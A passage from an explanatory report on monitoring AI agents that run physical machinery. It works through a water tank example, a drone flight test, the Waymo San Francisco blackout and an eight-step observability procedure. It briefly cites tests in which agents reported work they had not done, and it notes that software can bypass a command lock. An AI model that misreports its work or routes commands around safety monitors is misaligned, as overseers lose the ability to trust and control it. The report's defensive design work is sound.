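The aviation standard ASTM F3269-21 describes a similar design but leaves designers to choose the thresholds, as Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*. Designers also have to decide when the agent may take control again. If the tank's monitor returned control as soon as the level fell below 8 metres, the pump might switch on and off repeatedly. Requiring two fresh readings below 7 metres would prevent most of this switching.

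### Authority that expires

When readings stop, the monitor can still calculate the highest level the water could have reached:

worst-case level = last reading + 0.15 + 0.12 × minutes since that reading.

The 0.15 metres is three standard errors of the gauge. If the last reading was 7 metres, the worst case after 10 minutes is

7 + 0.15 + 1.2 = 8.35 metres.

It passed 8 metres after about 7 minutes, so the fallback should already have stopped the pump. In effect, the agent may run the pump for only a limited time after each reading. Al-Eryani shows that when the measurements fit both safe and dangerous states, the best monitor bases its action on all the states that fit, not just one.

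The pump's controller has to enforce the time limit, because a stop command can't arrive over a broken link. The agent could send commands such as "80% power until 2:07", and the controller would stop the pump at 2:07 unless it had received a new command based on a newer reading. If the controller didn't require a newer reading, the agent could keep extending the time limit using the same old one. The time limit doesn't protect against a frozen gauge, which keeps sending old values with new timestamps.

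Most of these stops would be unnecessary, because the water rarely rises at the fastest possible rate. The table assumes that the link loses 1% of messages at random.

| Last reading | Time until the pump stops | Lost messages in a row that cause a stop | Frequency of stops at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 m | 2.9 minutes | None | Before every reading |
| 7 m | 7.1 minutes | 1 | About 3 a day |
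| 6.5 m | 11.3 minutes | 2 | About one every 5 weeks |
| 6 m | 15.4 minutes | 3 | About one every 10 years |

Keeping the tank a metre lower almost eliminates needless stops, but it reduces stored water by 50 cubic metres. The results would be worse at a site where storms interrupt the link for an hour at a time.

A designer can instead reduce the agent's authority in stages. If the last reading was 7 metres, the level could be as high as 7.75 metres when the next reading is due. If that reading doesn't arrive, the controller could cut the pump to a quarter of full power. If the pump is the only source of inflow, the remaining 0.25 metres would then take more than 8 minutes to fill, long enough for the following reading to arrive.

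Another option is to allow a higher worst-case level when data are missing, since a local controller can stop the pump within a minute. A limit of 9 metres would give the agent about 15 minutes after a reading of 7. But it would use half of the 2 metres between the alarm level and the rim, which the tank may need if the gauge is biased.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping the pump for a few minutes does little harm. In a long outage, consumers drawing 0.03 cubic metres per second would empty the tank from 7 metres in about 3 hours and 15 minutes. If firefighters depend on the water, "pump off" is a safe state only for that long. Two float switches could then take over, one starting the pump at 4 metres and the other stopping it at 7. Pumping this way might use more electricity than under the agent's control, but it needs no link or gauge.

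Other machines have much less time, or can't stop at all.

| Machine | What happens if it just stops | A better fallback | What the fallback still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless truck in an empty warehouse aisle | Usually only a delay | Stop | Working brakes |
| Car in traffic | It may block a lane or an ambulance | Pull over | A view of the road |
| Reactor whose contents produce heat | It may overheat if cooling stops too | Stop the feed and keep cooling | Coolant and power |
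| Aircraft in flight | It falls | Hold, divert or land | Position, height and enough energy |

The last column is important because whatever cut off the agent's data may also have cut off the fallback's. Stopping usually requires the least information. Pulling over requires more, because the car has to detect anyone beside it or, as in the Cruise accident, underneath it. A fallback should therefore have its own sensors for the information it needs, and designers should test it with the agent's data missing.

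Holding also works only for a limited time. Torens and colleagues consider an air taxi whose camera wrongly detects a person on the landing pad. The aircraft can hover, ask a pilot for help or fly to another pad, so the mistake isn't immediately dangerous. It becomes dangerous if these options run out, for example when the same false detection occurs at several pads at once.

### A flight test of operating limits

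A monitor can also stop a machine from acting on a learned component's output when conditions differ from those the component was designed for. In October 2022, Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tested this on a six-rotor drone that stood in for an air taxi. A neural network searched camera images for people on the ground, represented by mannequins. The monitor checked that the drone was inside a permitted area, 20 to 50 metres high and flying at no more than 10 metres per second, with its camera within 10 degrees of vertical.

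The drone made 12 flights, six of them deliberately outside these limits. The researchers labelled 587 randomly chosen images and compared the network's detections with the labels.

| Images | Precision (share of detections that were correct) | Recall (share of mannequins detected) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Within the limits | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The limits clearly identified where the network worked badly, using simple measurements such as height and speed. But the network still missed 13% of the mannequins within the limits, where the monitor would have accepted its output. An air taxi also has to descend through the last 20 metres to land, which is below the network's minimum permitted height. Anyone who walked onto the pad at that stage would need another form of protection.

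On one flight the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy (here a measure of contrast) hardly changed, but sharp edges never made up more than 1% of the image, compared with at least 10% in normal images. A simple check could therefore detect this fault if it measured sharp edges rather than the other three properties.

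The monitor was not connected to the autopilot, so the test did not show whether the drone could switch to a fallback in time. Stricter limits would leave the aircraft without a usable detector more often. Torens and colleagues note that frequent interruptions could make such a system impractical.

### One supervisor, many machines

Many designs use a person at a remote screen as the fallback. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, examines this practice at seven American companies that run autonomous vehicles. Remote staff generally respond to requests from the car or approve a manoeuvre rather than steer. Among the companies that disclosed a figure, the average one-way delay on the link ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels 1.4 to at least 4.2 metres in that time. No US federal standard limits the delay. Several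 companies said their cars are often designed to reach a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling over, if they can't contact a person in time.

A remote assistant also has less context than a driver. Every company told Markey's office that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. But the NTSB found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus that was displaying its stop sign. The car had been stationary until the assistant answered. A machine should therefore treat a supervisor's confirmation as one more reading that could be wrong.

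Staffing can cause much longer delays than the network. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one assistant for about 43 cars, which is enough if cars rarely need help and don't all need it at once.

Alarm engineers in the process industries often use a benchmark of about 150 alarms a day per operator, or roughly one every ten minutes. Fifty tanks with detectors that each raise 2.9 false alarms a day would produce 145 a day, nearly reaching the benchmark with false alarms alone.

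A daily average also does not show the worst case, in which a storm fills all fifty tanks at once. A tank overflows 16.7 minutes after it reaches the alarm level. Two readings and stopping the pump can take 11 of those minutes, which leaves 5.7 for decisions. An operator who needs 3 minutes per tank would save only one, even if every decision was right, so the other 49 need an automatic stop.

### The San Francisco power cut

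On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's filing to the state regulator (Waymo, 2026), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and they wait until somebody answers.

For the first few hours, this caused no notable problems. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

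A slight overload is enough to cause long waits. Suppose 70 assistants need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 140 a minute. If 150 requests arrive every minute, 600 cars will be waiting after an hour, and the last of them will wait more than four minutes.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without help. Waymo says some of these stops had other causes, such as traffic, and that the cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the stops. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the company also said its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals.

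SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary of a city hearing by San Francisco's transportation authority, gives a less favourable picture. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation. (The summary also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which seems to confuse the number of stops with the number of cars.)

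Waiting for confirmation is a sensible precaution for a single car. It failed because the power cut left hundreds of cars needing confirmation at the same time from the same group of people. In safety-standard terms, this was a common-cause failure of the fallback, and testing one car at one dark signal would not have revealed it.

### What changed in 2026

By the end of January, Waymo had added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It had also added a way to mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. The second change is more useful because it removes the need for most confirmations rather than having people give them faster.

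California's motor vehicle department updated its autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026. Companies must now describe how their cars reach a minimal risk condition, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The department can also now restrict a company's fleet size, hours or area, whereas before it could only suspend or revoke a permit. Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. This is a rare legal deadline for a remote supervisor, although it doesn't cover requests from the cars.

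Companies must also report every "immobilization", including how long it lasted, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of the company's cars stopped at once. But the term covers only cars that somebody has to retrieve or drive away, so by Waymo's figures, at most about 60 of the 1,593 long stops in December would have qualified. A car that blocks a junction for ten minutes and then drives off by itself would not appear in these reports, even though it may have done as much harm as one that needed a tow truck.

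In November 2026, flooding disrupted the fleet again. Several cars caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets, and Waymo paused its San Francisco service, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). A few days later the company announced another pause, this time before the forecast storms arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The second pause is closer to good runtime assurance, because the company acted while its cars could still get off the streets on their own. But it also meant that nobody could take a ride, even on streets that stayed dry.

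### Can people run the plant by hand?

A plant's last fallback is often manual operation. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports the results of a survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company. The institute asked 696 industrial security practitioners whether their critical processes could run safely by hand, without the central control system, for more than 48 hours.

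| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Fully capable | 15% |
| Partially capable | 34% |
| Did not know | 40% |

In a smaller survey, every security executive who answered expected production to continue if attackers took over the company's office computers, and 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, cautions that the two surveys asked different questions, so the contrast doesn't prove the executives were wrong. Hinton also reports that seven vendors sponsored the research, several of which sell network monitoring tools. The questions concerned cyberattacks, not AI agents, and 48 hours is longer than many agent failures would last.

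Even so, the 40% who didn't know are a serious concern for anyone who plans to switch off an AI agent and let staff take over. Only 29% of respondents said their organisations test their recovery plans at least once a year, and 16% said theirs had never formally tested them. A plant that relies on manual operation as a fallback should proof-test it like any other safety device, for example by running a shift without the agent every few months. That would also keep operators in practice.

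Manual operation of a group of remote tanks depends mainly on travel time. If a storm cuts the links to fifty tanks with water levels at 7 metres and every pump stops, the water lasts a little over three hours. A technician who needs an hour to reach each tank would get to three before the rest ran dry.

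## What should be observable before an AI agent may run a machine?

A minimum observability requirement specifies which measurements an agent must have to operate, and how accurate, timely and independent they must be. No regulator, standards body or research group appears to have published a complete one for machinery run by AI agents, but several have proposed parts of one.

### What others have proposed

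Al-Eryani comes closest to a formal requirement, which is that the safety-relevant output must stay observable when some measurement channels are wrong. The work concerns mobile-phone networks under attack, but the mathematics also applies to faulty gauges. If a few protected channels alone determine the system's state, the output stays observable even when every other channel is wrong. In the example network, three protected counters raised the number of wrong channels that could be tolerated from two to six. An owner might therefore do better, and could save money, by buying a few very dependable sensors rather than many ordinary ones, although no physical sensor is as trustworthy as the proof requires.

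*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) gives a simpler test for monitors of AI agents. If two histories look the same to the monitor, the correct answer about safety must be the same for both. The tank's single gauge fails this test because its readings can't reveal a constant bias. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) proves that if safe and dangerous states look identical, a device that approves or blocks an agent's commands can't be both reliable and useful, however many observations it makes.

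Fernandez (2026), in *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority*, makes permission to act depend on the data available at the time. The software identifies which variables it needs to judge an action. If they are all available and certain enough, it allows or refuses the action. If any is missing or too uncertain, it halts and tries to get the missing information. It can also allow a narrower action when only some of the information is available. The examples are software tasks such as money transfers, but the same rule would suit a pump.

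A group of control-system suppliers, hosted by the International Society of Automation, proposed a different criterion in *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), which is not an official position of the society. Their "bright line" depends on the type of AI and on how critical the equipment is. On equipment of high or medium criticality, generative AI could only advise a human "command broker", who would make each decision. Machine learning that engineers can test as a deterministic system could act alone. Under this criterion, a deterministic controller could run the original tank. Determinism would make the controller easier to test, but it wouldn't supply the missing measurement, so the controller would send the same wrong command every time the gauge froze at 6 metres.

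Official work is at an early stage. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced in April that NIST, the US standards institute, was starting to develop guidance for critical infrastructure. The note mentions graceful degradation and fail-safe operation but sets no minimum for sensors. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes six levels of trust for AI-run robots, T0 to T5, which also cover capability, evidence and governance. The levels are intended for comparison and future standards, not for certification.

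Academic safety proofs don't settle what should be observable either. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a review of proofs about computer-controlled physical systems, found that researchers often underspecify their assumptions about sensing, including coverage, delay, noise and lost data.

### An eight-step procedure

The procedure below draws on the rules, proofs, accidents and tests in the earlier sections, but nobody has tried it as a whole. In the table, "rule" means that a standard or law already requires something similar of some machines. "Evidence" means that proofs, accidents or experiments support the step, and "inference" means that the step follows from them by reasoning alone.

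| Step | Mark | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the hazards and the safety-relevant output for each | Rule and inference | IEC 61511 requires process plants to list hazards; naming an output for each is an inference |
| 2. Show that measurements outside the agent's control determine each output | Evidence | Observability proofs, and tests in which agents reported work they had not done |
| 3. Add an independent sensor wherever a bias would stay hidden | Evidence | The same proofs, and the accidents at Texas City and Buncefield |
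| 4. Fix the greatest permitted age of data | Rule and inference | IEC 61511 requires safety functions to respond within the process safety time; applying this to an agent's data is an inference |
| 5. Define what missing data triggers | Rule | IEC 61511 covers faults in safety equipment; the EU Machinery Regulation covers lost connections from January 2027 |
| 6. Measure the monitor's misses and false alarms at the site's own data rate | Evidence | Detectors that became much less accurate on new data |
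| 7. Test the fallback and the loss of each sensor and link | Rule and evidence | IEC 61511 requires proof tests; the San Francisco power cut shows why fallbacks need testing on many machines at once |
| 8. Set conditions for suspending the agent | Rule and inference | The EU's AI Act will require users to suspend dangerous high-risk systems; the exact conditions are an inference |

### Choosing the measurements

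A monitor can check for a hazard once a designer has expressed it as a measurable quantity. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, give the example of a factory robot that must not hit anyone. The designer can require that the distance to the nearest obstacle, measured by a laser, exceed the robot's braking distance. For the tank, step 1 gives at least three hazards: the tank can overflow, it can run dry, and the pump motor can overheat. A monitor can check for the first two using the water level and for the third using the number of pump starts per hour.

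Step 2 rules out the agent's own reports and any reading the agent could alter. Al-Eryani proves that a monitor reading only agents' messages can't tolerate even one corrupted source. Agreement among several AI models doesn't help, because they may all be using the same bad data. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) addresses this problem in cloud databases by counting separate physical sources of evidence instead of agreeing models, so three models that read the same gauge would count as one source.

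In step 3, the designer takes each sensor in turn, supposes that its readings are off by a constant amount, and looks for another measurement that would reveal the error. If there is none, the machine needs another sensor, which must not fail for the same reason as the first. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists software, communications, calibration and power among the things that apparently redundant parts may share.

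### Old data and missing data

The time budget for alarms also gives the limit for step 4:

greatest gap between readings = process safety time − confirmation − decision − action.

If the result is zero or less, no sampling schedule can make the alarm work in time, and the machine needs a faster response or a physical change that slows the hazard. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) also points out that, in AI systems generally, a condition that held during a periodic check may fail before the next one.

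If the agent takes part in the response, its delay is also part of this sum, and the owner will probably have to measure it. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) reports that some tests of AI agents record how long a task takes, but none compares that time with a stated budget. An average is not enough, because the budget has to cover the slowest response.

For step 5, *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* recommends that a monitor distinguish whether a condition holds, has failed, or has an unknown status. Missing or stale data make the status unknown. If a monitor treats "no violation detected" as "safe", it will approve every command after its sensor stops working.

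The designer then decides what the machine does when a reading is "unknown". *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a safety test for humanoid robots controlled by language models, requires a protective stop whenever the camera disconnects. In the test, the language model receives this rule in its written instructions. On a working machine, a simple controller should enforce the rule so that the machine stops even if the agent ignores it. A camera may also freeze while still connected, so a frozen image needs a separate trigger.

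### Testing and suspension

Published accuracy figures are a poor substitute for the measurements in step 6. Ferreira and colleagues describe an earlier comparison in which several monitors were unsatisfactory despite good results in the papers that introduced them. The owner should run the monitor on the site's own readings, at the rate they actually arrive, and stage faults to see how many it detects.

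Small trials support only weak claims. At 95% confidence, a monitor that catches all 30 staged faults in a trial could still miss up to 10% of such faults, and one that runs for 90 days without a false alarm could still average up to about one a month. An owner who can't wait for a longer trial should assume these upper limits when deciding how much to rely on the monitor.

Step 7 is safest when done in stages. CISA and its partners recommend starting on equipment built for testing, moving to more realistic systems with real hardware, and only then testing in production. At each stage, engineers should remove each sensor and link in turn while the agent is running. They should also freeze each reading and shift it by a constant amount, because unplugging a cable tests only the easiest fault to detect. A site with two gauges, a float switch, a current sensor and a radio link has five single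 losses and ten pairs to test. The pairs are worth testing because one storm or power failure can remove two at once.

*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends that agents and people use a common lock so that they can't send an instrument conflicting commands, but it warns that software with its own direct connection can bypass the lock. Engineers should therefore also test whether any command can reach the pump without passing through the monitor.

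*HERA* (2026) describes an agent that measures quantum devices in a laboratory and is a good model for step 8. Before it may work alone, the agent must confirm every item on a checklist, for example that the magnet is at zero field and that the safety limits match the device. If the agent has any concern about safety, it stops and may resume only when the operator grants permission again. It stopped on one device when a leakage current began to rise unexpectedly fast, although the voltage was within limits. The operator judged the leakage acceptable and let the agent continue.

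At an unstaffed site, a separate controller should make these checks, because an agent with a bad gauge may have no concerns. Reasonable conditions for suspension include:

- two sensors that disagree by more than a set amount
- data older than the permitted age
- any action by the safety function
- an overdue proof test
- a change to the machine that could affect its hazards or sensors

An updated agent does not always have to repeat the whole procedure. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* proves that replacing the agent during a run does not change the limit on risk if every command passes through a sound gate. However, a new agent may depend on the safety equipment more often than the old one, so after an update the owner should at least return the agent to an advisory role for a trial period.

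### How much authority the agent gets

The result of the procedure determines the agent's role.

| Role | When it is appropriate | What controls the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Advise only | At least one step fails | A person or a conventional controller |
| Act within limits | Every step passes, and separate equipment enforces the limits | The agent, inside limits it can't change |
| Act freely | No command could cause serious harm, even if all monitoring failed | The agent |

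Some standards already tie what a machine may do to what it can sense. *Safety-aware Goal-oriented Semantic Sensing, Communication, and Control for Robotics* (2026) reports that ISO 3691-4, a standard for driverless industrial trucks, limits mobile robots that can't detect people to 0.3 metres per second. The low speed makes the robot's poor sensing less dangerous. An owner can similarly restrict an agent to slow changes or a narrow operating range until better sensors are installed.

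Limits on an agent's actions should be enforced as close to the equipment as possible. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* recommends treating an agent that controls instruments as a fallible operator, not as a safety controller. The instrument's built-in software or control layer should reject any request outside set limits on position, speed and exposure before it reaches the hardware.

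### Applying the procedure to the tank

The original tank's only instrument is a gauge that reports every 5 minutes. The improved design adds a second gauge of another type, such as a radar above the water if the first gauge measures pressure at the bottom. Both gauges report every 2 minutes. A separate high-level switch at 8 metres cuts the pump's power through its own contactor, without using the radio link.

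| | Original tank | Improved tank |
|---|---|---|
| A gauge reads half a metre low | Nothing reveals it | The other gauge disagrees, and the switch still trips at 8 m |
| Worst-case response to a high reading | 14 minutes | 8 minutes |
| The same, with one message lost | 19 minutes | 10 minutes |
| The same, with four lost in a row | 34 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Time from 8 m to overflow | 16.7 minutes | 16.7 minutes |
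| Result | Fails steps 3 and 4 | Passes steps 3 and 4 |

By the formula for step 4, with 2 minutes for confirmation, 3 for a decision and 1 to stop the pump, the greatest permitted gap in the improved design is

16.7 − 2 − 3 − 1 = 10.7 minutes.

Four lost messages in a row leave a gap of 10 minutes, which is just within the limit, but a fifth extends it to 12 minutes, which is too long. The original design permits a gap of only 7.7 minutes, so even one lost message exceeds the limit by leaving a gap of 10 minutes.

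A link that loses 1% of its messages at random would lose five in a row extremely rarely, but any 10-minute outage would cause five losses in a row. The second gauge doesn't help during an outage because both gauges share the link. The switch works at the tank, so it can still stop the pump within a minute, when the water is at about 8.1 metres.

For step 5, each command to the pump expires unless a fresh reading arrives. With 2-minute readings and the water at 7 metres, the pump stops needlessly only if three messages in a row are lost. If losses are random, this happens about once in four years, compared with about three times a day with 5-minute readings. The fallback float switches at 4 and 7 metres can take over after a longer outage or when the two gauges disagree.

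The agent may therefore only give advice when the original tank is in use. Limiting the agent to advice doesn't make the tank safe, because a person or a conventional controller relying on the same gauge would be misled by the same hidden bias. The owner should improve the tank whether a person, a controller or the agent runs the pump.

In the improved tank, the agent may act within limits once the monitor and fallback have also passed their tests on site. It can choose the pump's speed and timing to save electricity, while the local controller limits starts per hour and stops the pump if the level could have reached 8 metres.

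The owner could let the agent act freely only after removing the hazards. A drain that can safely carry away 0.1 cubic metres per second would make an overflow harmless, a second water supply would protect firefighters, and a thermal cut-out would protect the motor. At worst, the agent's mistakes would then waste water and electricity. Few machines that can do serious harm will reach this level.

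### The cost of retrofitting

Owners of old and scattered equipment may find the procedure too expensive. Sheh and Stanley say NIST's guidance must take into account legacy systems, physically distributed assets and limited resources, among other things. CISA and its partners note that older equipment often lacks standard data formats, which makes it harder to connect to AI. The improved tank also has two gauges that each send 720 readings a day, instead of one that sends 288, and this is a heavy load for a battery-powered transmitter.

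An owner can spread out these costs or avoid them. The high-level switch should come first because it prevents an overflow even when the gauge is wrong and the link is down. An extra reading on request can replace some of the scheduled ones. If even this costs more than the agent would save, the agent can stay in an advisory role. These options don't help an owner whose vessel has no place for another sensor, or who would have to shut down a plant for weeks to fit one. That owner loses the benefits of the agent and gets only lower risk in return.

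### Hazards that nobody listed

Step 1 depends on people thinking of the right hazards. For example, when the tank's safety switch cuts the pump's power, the sudden stop can send a pressure wave through the pipe and crack it. None of the sensors in the improved design measures pressure, and the designer who added the switch may not have considered this hazard. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) describes a household robot that serves spoiled milk because it can't smell. A more capable model wouldn't solve this, because the robot has no data about the smell.

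An owner can reduce the danger by limiting the agent to conditions that engineers have studied, reviewing near misses, and using an anomaly detector to find unusual behaviour. An agent can also sometimes notice something its limits didn't cover, as the laboratory agent did when it stopped at an unexpected leakage current. These measures aren't sufficient, because a detector can't react to a quantity that no sensor measures and the owner can't prove that a list of hazards is complete. Passing the procedure therefore means only that the owner can observe the known hazards, and the machine may still be unsafe.

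### More sensors, more false alarms

Every added sensor can also raise false alarms. Suppose the monitor compares the tank's two gauges every 2 minutes and raises an alarm when they differ by at least 0.21 metres (three standard errors). Random noise alone would cause about two false alarms a day. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

Averaging the differences over an hour largely solves this problem without more data. The monitor can then set the limit at 0.065 metres, which is five standard errors of the average. Noise would cause a false alarm about once in 200 years if the errors are independent, and the monitor would also detect smaller biases. A difference of half a metre could still raise an alarm immediately.

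Averaging doesn't help when a gauge sticks at a high reading and keeps the pump off. Strict checks can also make an agent useless. In an early 40-case trial by He and Yu, strict verification blocked every unsafe action but also all 19 repairs the agents should have made. He and Yu then let agents correct rejected evidence and run harmless diagnostic tests when the cause of a fault was unclear. Similarly, the tank's monitor can request another reading before it suspends the agent. If stopping and continuing are both dangerous, the owner may need a third gauge, which raises the objection about cost again.

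### Machines in open surroundings

The procedure is hardest to apply to machines that share their surroundings with people. For some of them, sensing range can take the place of a tank level. *SEAMLiS* (2026), a method for robots that explore unknown places, requires each robot to sense at least as far as its safety radius plus its braking distance. A warehouse truck that moves at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs

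2² ÷ (2 × 1) = 2 metres

to stop. With a safety radius of half a metre, it must sense obstacles at least 2.5 metres away, and a delay of half a second adds another metre. At 0.3 metres per second, the same truck stops in less than 5 centimetres.

This works less well when stopping isn't enough. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) sets a similar "sensing-adequacy requirement", but explains that a robot that can avoid either of two newly detected obstacles alone may still be unable to avoid both together. A learned estimate of the safe region can also be wrong, so it needs an extra margin.

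No single simple measurement is enough for an AI agent to drive a car in traffic. Ferreira and colleagues explain that a laser can detect an object but can't reliably tell a pedestrian from another vehicle, and the car may have to respond differently to each. A car that stopped for every object would hardly move. A learned model can distinguish pedestrians from vehicles in camera images, but it may fail on something outside its training, such as a dog crossing the road.

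Applied strictly, the procedure would restrict every driverless taxi to giving advice. That could lead to more deaths if the taxis crash less often than human drivers. Regulators need other evidence for these machines, such as accident rates over many millions of kilometres, together with limits on speed, weather and area. Better sensors alone won't close this gap in the procedure.

### Were human operators ever held to this standard?

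It seems reasonable to demand more for an AI agent than the single gauge people have used to run remote tanks for decades. Some human operators already work under similar requirements. Nuclear regulators have long specified what control-room staff should be able to see, and American pipeline companies must check their operators' screens. A person on site also has information that an agent lacks, such as the sound of a pump still running.

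Another reason to require more of an agent than of a human operator is that an owner may install the same agent at hundreds of tanks, where it would repeat the same mistake under the same conditions. Human operators also make mistakes, but different operators are less likely to make the same one at the same time.

The objection is much stronger when the human operator sits in a distant control room and sees only the same faulty gauge. Evidence that is too poor for an agent is also too poor for that operator, and the agent might respond faster. The owner should then apply the observability requirement to the tank itself, whether a person or an agent runs it, because refusing only the agent would leave the danger in place.
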